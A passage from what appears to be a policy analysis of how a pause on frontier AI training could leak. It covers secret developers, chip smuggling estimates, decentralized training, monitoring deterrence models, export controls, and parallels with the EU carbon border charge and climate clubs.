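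These designs also place the delay at different stages. In Gan's scenario, a takeoff that would last 18 months at full speed lasts 30 if compute floors (minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research) leave 7.7% for capability research. By Gan's formula, the lab reaches the halfway point in capability in month 26 instead of month 15, so eleven of the twelve extra months come before that point. The rest of the takeoff, which carries three-quarters of the danger at full speed, takes about four months instead of three.

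A risk ceiling instead holds the lab back near the end, until safety research has reduced the danger enough. Gan finds that the ceiling delays development by 25 months if safety research is half as productive as expected, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Compute floors still delay development by 12 months in both cases, but the lab takes more risk.

Neither early nor late delay is always better. Gan also tested ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works, without a foreign rival and with each rule adjusted to reduce the lead by a year. Compute floors lowered the probability of catastrophe in all ten, by 15 to 71 percentage points. A risk ceiling's effect ranged from lowering it by 74 points to raising it by 24. Late delay did best when safety research became more productive as AI improved, or when the danger continued after the takeoff period.

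## Shifting to secret and unregistered developers

A lab that switches to a training method the pause doesn't cover is still obeying the rule. Other developers could break it by doing the banned work in places where inspectors aren't allowed to look or that they don't know about.

How much development could shift to secret and unregistered developers depends mostly on how many chips they could run unnoticed. A frontier-scale training run of 10^26 operations would take 23 days on 100,000 Nvidia H100s, 15 months on 5,000, and nearly eight years on 800.

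### Governments and companies with large data centres

Military and intelligence agencies could run the largest secret programmes, because a government can exempt them from its own pause rule and keep foreign inspectors out. Barnett expects some states would refuse to declare the chips in sensitive military data centres or to open classified research to inspection. Even a state with no secret programme would have trouble proving that it had none.

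A state could afford a frontier-sized cluster, but a site that large is hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an outside estimate that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Satellite images, electricity use and purchase records can help locate such sites. Few people can advance the frontier, so Barnett thinks others would also notice if a government recruited many of them.

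Smaller sites are harder to find. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret buildings. They worry about sites with around 5,000 chips. Several such sites could work together on one training run.

A covered company poses a different problem, since inspectors would know where its chips are but not what it runs on them. It could train a stronger model, use it only internally and record the training as customer use. Scher and Thiergart suggest that companies keep a register of the jobs their chips run, and that inspectors re-run a sample to check it. The company would then have to show that its unexplained chip-hours were too few for a banned training run.

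That test is hard for a big company to pass. If a company with a million H100s accounted for 95% of its chip-hours, the other 5% would still be enough for about 8 × 10^26 operations a year, or eight training runs at the limit. Inspectors would also need other evidence. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower protections to work well, and both could start immediately, while most of the technical methods need years of development.

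### Buyers of smuggled chips

The best evidence on hidden compute comes from estimates of how many AI chips smugglers have brought into China. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, extrapolated from known cases to a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS 2025). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's figure of 450,000 is well within that range.

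Epoch AI estimated the number of these chips in two ways. The first estimate starts from indictments and news reports, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or left legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI reduced this figure to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up for undetected cases. It assumed, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators had detected about 25% of the smuggling, with a possible range of 10% to 80%. This gave a median estimate of 530,000.

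The second count multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by their likely sales, and gives 700,000. The two counts roughly agree, which is reassuring, but they draw on some of the same cases and news investigations. The high end of each count's range is also about nine or ten times the low end.

Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in one large smuggling case, the difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents, though nobody has shown that all of the unmatched imports were AI chips.

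The alleged total depends heavily on one disputed case. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and an Nvidia audit in late 2025 could not find about 50,000 of them. These make up nearly 40% of the alleged total in H100-equivalents. Nvidia has since said it located "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Epoch AI's model already allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

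Other evidence suggests that the documented cases are an undercount. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because they cover six months of records and include only chips that those records explicitly mention.

The two largest alleged smuggling cases each involve more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, so a single route could in principle supply a frontier training run. But most known sellers deal in dozens or hundreds of chips, and their customers are scattered. Some smuggled chips may have reached a leading developer. Grunewald cites financing documents that describe Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents.

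Smuggling on this scale leaves traces. In most of the alleged cases, a little-known company ordered far more chips than its business could use. The servers that one Bangkok firm reportedly received would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when all of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts. But investigators often noticed these signs only after the chips had gone, which would be too late to stop a secret training run that took a few weeks.

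### Small groups and scattered machines

People can also train a model on computers in many places, connected by the ordinary internet. Each machine or small cluster works alone for a while and then exchanges a compressed summary of what it has learned. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run up to March 2026. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join. The resulting model performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

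The next table compares that run with a smaller scattered run from Pluralis, described in *Agora* (2026), and with one that Marin, an open project, began on a single small cluster in August 2026. The Covenant-72B figure is an estimate based on the size of the model and its training data.

| Training run | Where it ran | Operations | Times smaller than a 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis 8B | Scattered machines, May to June 2026 | 3 × 10^22 | 3,200 |
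| Covenant-72B | Scattered clusters | 5 × 10^23 | 200 |
| Marin 535B | 11 server racks, about three months | 2.7 × 10^24 (planned) | 37 |

Marin's hardware and compute figures come from Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a Chinese news report. According to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026), the racks hold 792 chips and the team has ten full-time staff. So a small group with one modest cluster can do about five times as much training as the largest scattered run. Such a cluster draws perhaps 1.5 megawatts, too little to stand out on a satellite image or an electricity grid. A small group that wanted to stay hidden therefore seems more likely to use an ordinary cluster than a network of volunteers.

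Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the largest decentralized training runs are about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs but have been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends held, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years. If a pause stopped growth at the frontier while decentralized runs kept growing at the same rate, they would catch up in 2.3 years.

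Epoch AI doubts that such networks can find enough chips to keep growing at that rate. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, a fifth of a 10^26 run. A network with as much money behind it as Bitcoin could reach 3 × 10^27. Scattered training is also less efficient and might need six times the compute for the same result with 10,000 participants. Lidin and colleagues had to extend their schedule because fewer people took part than they had planned.

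Secrecy would make recruitment harder still. The large decentralized training runs recruited participants by advertising, and anyone can watch them on public dashboards. A secret group couldn't advertise, so it would have to rely on people it already trusted.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes limits strict enough to cover small clusters. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor those above 10^22, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations. Marin's run would break the limit on operations, and each Covenant participant, with about 20 H100-equivalents or more, would have too many chips. Enforcing the agreement would mean finding hardware worth around $500,000, which is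 far harder than finding a large data centre.

### Trends that make secrecy easier

Barnett describes a "closing window" in which governments could still restrain AI, and lists several trends that could close it. Chips are spreading to more countries, and companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods for distributed training. Companies are also trying to automate AI research, which would let a secret project make progress with few human researchers. Someone may also train a dangerous model. It would need only a few chips to run, and nobody could prove they had deleted it.

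More efficient training methods add to all of these. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a cluster like Marin's could match the capability of today's 10^26 run in about 19 months. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly during a pause, but Barnett considers efficiency gains almost impossible to reverse, while governments might still recover hidden chips with great effort.

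Barnett doesn't say when the window would close, and argues that nobody could know in advance how many untracked chips are too many. That is a good reason to start tracking chips early, which costs little, but a weaker reason to pause immediately, because a pause is most exposed to secret work if it begins before governments can check compliance.

### What two arms treaties missed

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets would accept no more than three.

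Testing then moved underground. The Soviet Union carried out two underground tests before the treaty and more than 490 afterwards. The United States conducted 815 underground tests, most of them after 1963, compared with 215 above ground or under water. The underground tests were legal, and seismographs picked up many of them. The treaty still greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it did not stop the three countries from developing new weapons. An AI rule that exempted military sites because nobody could inspect them might similarly move development to those sites instead of stopping it.

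The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme, which by some estimates employed as many as 60,000 people at its peak. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no detailed inside account until a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

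A determined state can hide a very large effort for more than a decade if nobody has the right to inspect it. AI development would be harder to hide than a biological weapons program in one respect, because it needs chips that only a few factories make, whereas the equipment for growing bacteria has many ordinary uses.

### How much monitoring would deter cheating

Gan models two countries that have agreed to pause, each of which could secretly resume. Monitoring turns up evidence of cheating at an average rate of *m* findings a month. The other country has *w* months to respond before the cheat gains a decisive advantage. The chance of catching the cheat in time is then:

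1 − e^(−*mw*)

In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country. Cheating successfully is worth 3.2, and being caught is worth 1.0, because the other country then resumes too and both end up in a race. A country that cheats therefore stands to gain 0.7 or lose 1.5, so cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught reaches 0.7/2.2, or 32%.

Written as a condition on the detection rate, this is:

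*m* ≥ *ξ* / *w*, where *ξ* = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383

The term *ξ* measures the temptation to cheat. At the start of the pause, *w* is 12 months, the time a follower six months behind needs to catch up with a halted leader. The monitors therefore need to make 0.383/12, or about 0.032, findings a month, which is one every 31 months on average.

A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a government that weighs the odds as Gan assumes, but one that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. Cutting that figure to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which, at the prices Gan uses, would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement.

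The Soviet case suggests how far monitoring could fall short without inspections. If the 1989 defection counts as the first finding that other governments could act on, detection took more than 14 years from when the convention took effect. That is about 0.006 findings a month, or a 7% chance of detection within a year. One case can't establish a rate, but this is less than a fifth of what Gan's example requires.

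The required rate also rises during the pause. Both countries keep adding chips, so a secret programme that starts later catches up sooner. This shortens *w*, so monitors have to find the evidence faster to keep the same 32% chance. The next table shows the cost to each country, which cannot exceed the 1.5 that each gains from cooperating.

| Month of the pause | Time to respond (*w*) | Findings needed per month | Cost of monitoring |
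|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 when *w* falls to 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9. After that, neither country would willingly pay for enough monitoring, and the agreement ends even though the gap between their models hasn't changed. Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling the price prevents the agreement from starting. If a country needs two months to restart its own programme after a finding, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9.

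Gan chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The example also treats a temporary lead as decisive. In the same simulation, a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause would still finish the takeoff period before a cheating follower, so the follower would have little reason to cheat if only finishing first mattered.

The shrinking window depends less on these choices than on the growth in chips, so a pause that also limited chip purchases could last longer. Gan finds that the agreement would end in month 10.9 if compute doubled every three months instead of every six. Countries with similar amounts of compute also have less time to respond. At the baseline price, no agreement could start if the follower had as much compute as the leader, because the follower would catch up in 4.4 months.

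### Why hidden work makes leakage look smaller

Secret training by outsiders is missing from the measured rise in training outside a pause. Secret training by covered developers makes the measured fall inside it too large. Both errors push the estimated leakage rate down:

true leakage = (measured rise + hidden rise outside) / (measured fall − hidden training inside)

Suppose covered developers appear to cut 60 units of training and outsiders appear to add 15, so measured leakage is 25%. If outsiders secretly add another 6 units and covered developers secretly continue 6 of the 60 they appeared to cut, true leakage is 21/54, or 39%.

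Only hidden work that the pause causes should count as leakage. If inspectors first discover a military programme during the pause, they may mistake it for new activity and overestimate leakage, even though it would have run anyway and belongs in the baseline. But estimates will usually be too low, because a pause gives developers a new reason to hide, as China's ban on bitcoin mining did for miners.

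Estimators can't remove this error, but they can put limits on it, for example by dividing the hidden work they find by a plausible detection rate. If investigators confirm 2 units of new secret training by outsiders, Epoch AI's range of 10% to 80% for that rate implies a true figure between 2.5 and 20 units. Adding the 15 units done openly puts leakage between 29% and 58%. The range is wide, but counting only confirmed cases would give 28%, which is below all of it.

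Another way to estimate the number of secret projects is to compare two lists of cases. If journalists find 20 secret projects, customs officers find 15, and 5 are on both lists, then the journalists found a third of the officers' cases. If the journalists also found a third of all cases, there are about 60, half of them on neither list. This assumes that the two groups search independently. In practice both tend to find the biggest and most careless projects, so the true number is probably higher.

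The supply of chips limits how much frontier training could shift to secret and unregistered developers. To calculate the upper limit, inspectors could subtract the chips they have located from those that factories have made, and assume that all the missing ones are training frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips amount to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, while the five largest American developers would idle roughly 3 million in a joint pause. If all the smuggled chips switched to frontier training, they would replace between 10% and 53% of the lost compute. The real figure would be much lower, because many of these chips are already used for other things and few owners have enough in one place.

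Time leakage is harder to bound because it depends on the fastest developer, not on the total amount of training. A secret project could add almost nothing to the world's training and still be the first to reach a dangerous capability. The cautious assumption for time leakage is that the largest cluster that inspectors can't account for has been training since the pause began.

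## Border measures for AI models and chips

A government that pauses its own developers has little direct authority over foreign ones, but it can decide what they may sell in its market and what they may buy from its companies. The EU uses its control over market access to limit carbon leakage. Since January 2026, its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism has charged importers for the emissions released in making certain goods. In Branger and Quirion's review, such charges lowered the leakage rate by about 6 percentage points. AI has no exact equivalent, though several rules and proposals would serve part of the same purpose.

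### How the EU's carbon charge works

The EU's carbon border charge applies to cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen, according to the European Commission's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism*. Iron, steel and aluminium make up about 85% of these imports by value, according to Riddell and Bonnet's guide for exporters, *Navigating the European Union’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2026). For most of the goods, companies that import no more than 50 tonnes a year pay nothing. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2083* (2025) sets this threshold so that at least 99% of the emissions stay covered.

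The importer starts with the embedded emissions, meaning those released in making the product and its main inputs, such as the pig iron in steel. For cement and fertilisers, but not for steel, these include emissions from generating the factory's electricity.

A foreign producer can have an accredited verifier confirm its actual emissions. Otherwise the importer must use a default value for that product and country, which the EU deliberately sets high. Most default values also carry a mark-up of 10% in 2026, rising to 30% from 2028. If a country has no reliable data, the default is the average of the ten exporting countries with the highest emissions.

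The importer then makes two deductions. The first keeps imports from being treated worse than goods from European producers, who still receive many of their emission permits free. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2620* (2025), this deduction is a product benchmark multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the free permits disappear. OPIS's *Provisional CBAM Calculation Values Pass Committee Vote* gives the factor as 97.5% in 2026 and 77.5% in 2029. It should reach zero by 2034.

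The second deduction is for carbon prices paid abroad. Under rules that the Commission issued in November, importers can deduct only what the producer paid, after subtracting free permits and refunds (Haas, 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). The Commission recognises schemes in China, India, South Korea, Turkey, Britain and several other countries.

Put together, the charge on a tonne of product is:

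(embedded emissions − benchmark × factor) × certificate price − carbon price already paid

The next table works this out for a tonne of Chinese hot-rolled steel made in a blast furnace and imported in the third quarter of 2026. The certificate price that quarter was €82.32 per tonne of carbon dioxide (Crane 2026, *SKDM’de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro*). The emissions and benchmarks come from Sandbag's *EU Steelmaking The EU ETS money is coming*. The example assumes that a further EU-wide correction factor stays at 1.

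| | With verified emissions | With the default value |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded emissions | 1.84 tonnes | 3.49 tonnes |
| Deduction for free permits | 1.14 tonnes | 1.34 tonnes |
| Emissions charged | 0.70 tonnes | 2.15 tonnes |
| Charge | €58 | €177 |

A producer that won't have its emissions verified therefore pays about three times as much. If the Chinese mill had already paid €10 in carbon costs on that tonne of steel, the verified charge would fall to roughly €48. Without free permits, it would be €151 at the same certificate price.

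These measures protect European producers only in their home market. A European steelmaker selling in Egypt competes with mills that pay no carbon price, and it is losing its free emissions permits. IISD points out that refunding the carbon price on exports would weaken the incentive to cut emissions and might count as a prohibited subsidy under world trade rules. The Commission has instead proposed a temporary fund for exposed industries, paid for with a quarter of the charge's revenue, according to ICAP's *EU CBAM enters compliance phase and outlines path ahead*.

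Another gap is that a foreign company with one clean mill and one dirty one can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, without cutting its emissions. Trade economists call this resource shuffling. Manufacturers can also import finished goods that aren't on the list, which is why the Commission wants to add 180 products rich in steel or aluminium from 2028.

### Conditions on selling AI

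Four kinds of rule could play a similar part for AI.

| Measure | What officials check | Whom it reaches | What it could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on selling a model | How the developer trained it | Developers that want customers in that market | Labs moving abroad and selling back home |
| Bans on AI from uncertified countries | How well the country regulates AI | All developers there, and exporters that use their models | Labs moving to countries with lax rules |
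| Limits on cloud access | Who is renting chips, and how many | Developers that rent from covered providers | Training on rented chips abroad |
| Chip export controls | The chip, the buyer and the destination | Developers with no other source of good chips | Expansion by foreign rivals |

The EU's AI Act already puts conditions on selling AI models. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, even one trained outside the EU, but the act doesn't require anyone to stop training. To support a pause, a government would also have to require that the seller had done no training above the limit anywhere since the pause began. This condition would need to cover models the developer keeps for its own use. Otherwise a company could engage in the AI version of resource shuffling by selling an old, compliant model abroad while training a stronger one at home.

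How much such a condition would deter a developer depends on where it earns its money. Suppose a share *s* of its profits comes from markets that would exclude it, and that breaking the pause would raise its profits everywhere else by a fraction *g*. Breaking the pause pays only if:

*g* > *s* / (1 − *s*)

A lab that left California but still earned 70% of its profits from Americans would have to more than triple its profits elsewhere to make up for losing the American market. A Chinese company that earned 10% of its profits in the markets that excluded it would need to increase its profits elsewhere by only 11%. A market condition therefore strongly discourages relocation but does little to restrain a foreign rival with a large market of its own. Like the carbon charge, it also doesn't protect the paused companies' sales in third countries, where an uncovered rival could offer a better model.

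Trager and colleagues (2023) go further in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposing that an international organisation certify countries, not companies, according to how well they regulate AI. Member countries would ban imports of any product whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country, and would stop selling uncertified countries specialised chips. The proposal is modelled on civil aviation, where an international body audits each country's safety oversight and other countries can turn away airlines from countries that fall short.

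Certifying countries is simpler than inspecting every developer. It also makes resource shuffling harder, since a country fails if it allows any of its developers to break the rules. But a company that follows the rules still loses its exports if its country fails. IISD describes the same trade-off for carbon, where charging imports by their country's average emissions stops shuffling but penalises the cleanest producers.

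Tracing AI through supply chains would be much harder than tracing carbon. Most of the carbon emitted in making a car comes from a few basic materials, so a rule on steel and aluminium covers a lot of it. A car company might use an AI model to design the engine, write the software and answer customers' letters, and none of this would show in the finished car, so customs officers would have to rely on declarations from suppliers. The ban would probably work for products that consist mainly of a model, such as a chatbot or a coding tool, but become a formality for most other goods.

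Limits on cloud access would act earlier, on training itself. Under a pause, American cloud companies could refuse to rent large blocks of chips, at home or abroad, to any developer that had not accepted the pause's limit. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent more than a third of their compute abroad. If they lost all of it, their own research would slow by about a fifth, assuming research speed scales with the square root of compute. But some of these chips belong to local companies in Southeast Asia, which an American rule could reach only through conditions on the sale of the chips. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the export rules to remote use of chips.

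### How far chip export controls have slowed China

Unlike the carbon charge, export controls withhold something a developer needs, regardless of what it sells. They can therefore affect developers that would not care about losing customers abroad, such as a military laboratory or a company that gives its models away. During a pause, they would also keep the chips that paused companies gave up from reaching buyers in restricted countries.

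Critics say the American export controls of October 2022 mostly encouraged China to find other ways to get advanced chips. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, an opinion piece from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, concludes that "capability migrated rather than disappeared", noting that within a year the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making advanced 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone.

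The example is weaker evidence than it seems. The analysis firm TechInsights had reported a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022, before those controls existed. Making phone chips also doesn't mean SMIC can make good AI chips in quantity, and Huawei's output of AI chips is still tiny compared with Nvidia's.

Bornstein and Bedi argue more convincingly that scarcity pushed Chinese developers to use their chips more efficiently. DeepSeek became known for models that activate only some of their parameters for each word, and the controls may well have hastened this work. But American companies also had good reasons to save compute, and Google researchers had built large models of this kind years earlier. A company that gets more out of each chip would also gain more from extra chips, so the controls can still hold back efficient developers.

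Chinese companies' behaviour suggests that the controls hurt them. They rent chips in other countries and pay smugglers for banned ones, which they would be unlikely to do if Chinese chips were as good and as plentiful. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

China's lag of about seven months shows no clear upward trend, but this doesn't prove that the export controls have no effect. A follower that loses access to chips doesn't necessarily fall further behind every month. As the gap widens, it has more to copy, until it matches the leader's pace again, with a longer lag.

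Gan's formula, in which a follower's speed is its own research plus a fixed share of its gap to the leader, gives a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose Chinese developers are seven months behind and half of their progress comes from their own research. Suppose also, as a guess, that they would have twice the compute without the controls. Their own research would then be about 41% faster, and their lag would settle at around four months.

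The controls would matter even more during a pause, when China would have to rely increasingly on its own research. On the same assumptions, China would catch up after about ten months of an American halt with the controls in place, and after about five without them. If Chinese developers did three-quarters of the work themselves, then without the controls they would already have caught up. The estimate is crude, but the controls can clearly have a large effect even while China's lag holds steady.

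The controls have also changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 limits. In May it dropped a planned worldwide licensing system that would have capped chip sales to most countries. It allowed H20 sales again that summer in return for a share of the revenue, and in December it announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power.

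In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences to export the H200 to China case by case, with limits on volume, while the newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. That month, Bornstein and Bedi described the policy as loosening. In 2025 Chinese regulators had discouraged companies from buying the H20, partly to create demand for Chinese chips. If that demand eventually produces a strong chip industry, the controls will have slowed China for a time but left the United States with less leverage later.

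### Paying companies to stay

Governments can also reduce leakage by compensating the companies that might leave. In climate policy they mostly do this with free permits. They usually set the number of permits by multiplying a company's output by a benchmark for how much an efficient producer would emit per unit, so a steelmaker gets more permits if it makes more steel and none if it moves its plant abroad.

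Suppose a European mill emits 1.84 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel and gets free permits for 1.14 of those tonnes. If permits cost €82 a tonne, the mill pays about €58 per tonne of steel instead of €151, but it still saves €8 if it cuts its emissions by a tenth of a tonne. However, IISD reports some evidence that companies with more free permits cut their emissions less, perhaps because they expect permits to lose value.

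European politicians still favor giving producers free emissions permits. The Commission's July 2026 review of the permit market would increase free allocation, according to *EU ETS amendments* (Neder, 2026). The charge on imports has to match the treatment of European producers, so more free permits should mean a lower charge at the border.

Bornstein and Bedi's cap-and-trade scheme applies the same idea to AI. To prevent what they call "AI leakage", the government would give companies free computing allowances, based on how much computing each company does and a benchmark for the electricity an efficient company would use.

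Their model shows why free allowances can still reduce computing. A company that uses *x* units of computing gets better results but pays *a* for each unit. Without allowances, its best choice is:

*x* = (*k* / *a*)^(1/(*k* + 1))

The constant *k* describes how quickly extra computing improves the results. If allowances trade at a price *b*, each unit the company uses is one it can't sell, so its cost per unit rises from *a* to *a* + *b*. With *k* at 1 and *b* equal to *a*, the company uses 29% less. The number of free allowances isn't in the formula, so giving the company more of them doesn't weaken this effect.

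That result treats the free allocation as fixed. Under the scheme, a company that computes more this year receives more allowances later, which partly weakens its incentive to compute less. The scheme also limits only inference, so it isn't a pause on development. Bornstein and Bedi think a cap on development would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research". If companies needed allowances to serve customers but not to train models, some might move chips into training.

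Free carbon permits work because they lower a company's total bill without changing what it pays to emit one more tonne of carbon. A ban on training sets no such price, so the government would have to pay companies cash for training they don't do.

Such payments are hard to design well. Only the developer knows what its next model would have earned, and it would have an incentive to exaggerate. Companies with no serious plans might announce some to get paid. The money might persuade a lab to stay, but a rival abroad could still take its customers.

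The US policy of paying farmers to take land out of production is a rough precedent. Wu (2000), in *Slippage Effects of the Conservation Reserve Program*, estimated that for every 100 acres retired in the central United States, farmers brought 20 acres of other land into use, a leakage rate of 20%, though other economists later disputed the method. Displacement occurred despite the payments because higher crop prices encouraged landowners outside the programme to farm more land.

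A modest form of compensation might still make sense for a pause. The government could buy safety research or computing time from paused companies, on condition that they kept their teams together and trained nothing elsewhere. It would get something useful for the money and would not have to guess at lost profits.

### Climate clubs and the size of the penalty

A border charge makes outsiders' exports less attractive, but it is a poor way to get their governments to join. For example, only 0.7% of Vietnam's exports fall under the EU's carbon border charge. A country that charges for carbon itself collects money that would otherwise go to the EU, but only on the goods that the EU's charge covers.

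In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed a blunter approach. Members would agree on a minimum carbon price and, to make staying out expensive, put the same small tariff on all imports from non-members, whatever their carbon content. Nordhaus simulated whether 15 regions would join, with each joining if membership left it better off.

With no tariff, the club collapsed, because every region preferred to let the others pay for cutting emissions. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few percent was enough to bring in most regions. At $100, even a 10% tariff was far too low to do so. One reason is that the cost of joining rises much faster than the carbon price. If it rises with the square of the price, as in simple models, a club that charges $100 costs its members 16 times as much as one that charges $25. But the damage a small tariff does to non-members grows only roughly in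 proportion to the tariff.

A halt to frontier training resembles a very high carbon price, which suggests that mild penalties would not be enough to make countries join, though some would give up far more than others. Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates would give up some data-centre business and hopes of future AI industries, so a small penalty might be enough to stop labs from relocating there. China, the main rival, would give up its place near the frontier and might refuse to join even if the penalty were large.

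A club could offer its members larger benefits in AI than in climate policy, because a few countries control the best chips. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States that refused to join would face sanctions, visa bans, and export controls on chips and chip-making equipment. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months, and that a joint pause with China, without worldwide enforcement, would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

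That order seems right. By RAND's figures, the United States and China have nearly 90% of the world's compute capacity, so a club that included both could deny outsiders most of what they need. A club led by the United States alone would have to penalize China, the country best able to do without membership.

### Where AI differs from steel

Customs services could not keep out foreign AI models as they can steel, because a model's weights are a file that anyone can send over the internet, and many Chinese models are free to download. Customs services might not need to block them, because the aim is to stop foreign developers from profiting by breaking the pause. Hospitals and banks buy AI under contract from suppliers they can sue, and would not risk a fine to use a banned model. People who used one at home despite the ban would mostly bring the developer no money.

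Free models weaken this reply, because a developer funded by investors or a state can give away its weights and still take customers from the paused companies. A government could ban cloud companies from hosting such a model, but businesses in other countries would keep using it.

Even a cooperative company can find it difficult to divide a market by country. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend its most capable models in June 2026, and Anthropic could comply only by switching them off for everyone. Companies would need reliable ways to identify their customers before a government could depend on national rules about who may use what.

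A state developer is harder to influence. If a government pays for a frontier model because it wants military power, *s* in the formula for market access is zero, and a ban on sales will not change its plans. Export controls could still deprive it of chips, and broader sanctions could raise the cost to the country as a whole. But both would be less effective if the state believes that AI will decide its survival. Finke adds that a country's reputation matters most while it still gains from trade, and it is uncertain how much a country with very advanced AI would need from others. This suggests that penalties would work best before anyone had such a system.

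The carbon charge also depends on knowing how a product was made. A verifier can work out a mill's emissions from its fuel, materials and output, but can tell very little about a model's training compute from the finished model. This is because training methods improve so fast that two models with the same test scores may have needed very different amounts of compute.

Regulators could adapt the EU's use of default values by presuming that a model broke the limit unless the developer proved otherwise with records of its chips and the jobs they ran, checked by outside inspectors. In the steel example, a producer that provides no proof pays three times as much. An AI developer that provided none would lose access to the market, so the seller would bear the consequences of secrecy.

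Inspectors would also have to look at any model that helped to train the one on sale, because a developer could distil a hidden model into a smaller one with clean records. The carbon charge deals with a similar problem by counting emissions from a product's main inputs. Checking inputs would be less reliable for AI, because a developer could delete the hidden model's outputs after training, whereas a mill can't easily hide where its iron came from. The presumption would catch developers that refused inspection, but it could miss one that deceived inspectors carefully.

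Finally, trading partners may retaliate. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, the metals that many electronics and weapons makers need. After the US and Chinese presidents met, China suspended those controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its own export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. So retaliation can weaken a border measure within weeks. Nordhaus avoids this problem in his club proposal by assuming that countries would first amend trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation, but those amendments would themselves require a broad agreement.

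A pause that also stopped American companies from selling new frontier models would be easier to defend under world trade rules than the present controls, because those rules generally give countries more room to restrict products when they treat domestic and foreign ones alike. Just as the EU deducts carbon prices paid abroad from its border charge, the United States could admit models from any country that ran an equivalent pause. China could then regain access without submitting to American law, although it would have to let someone verify its pause.
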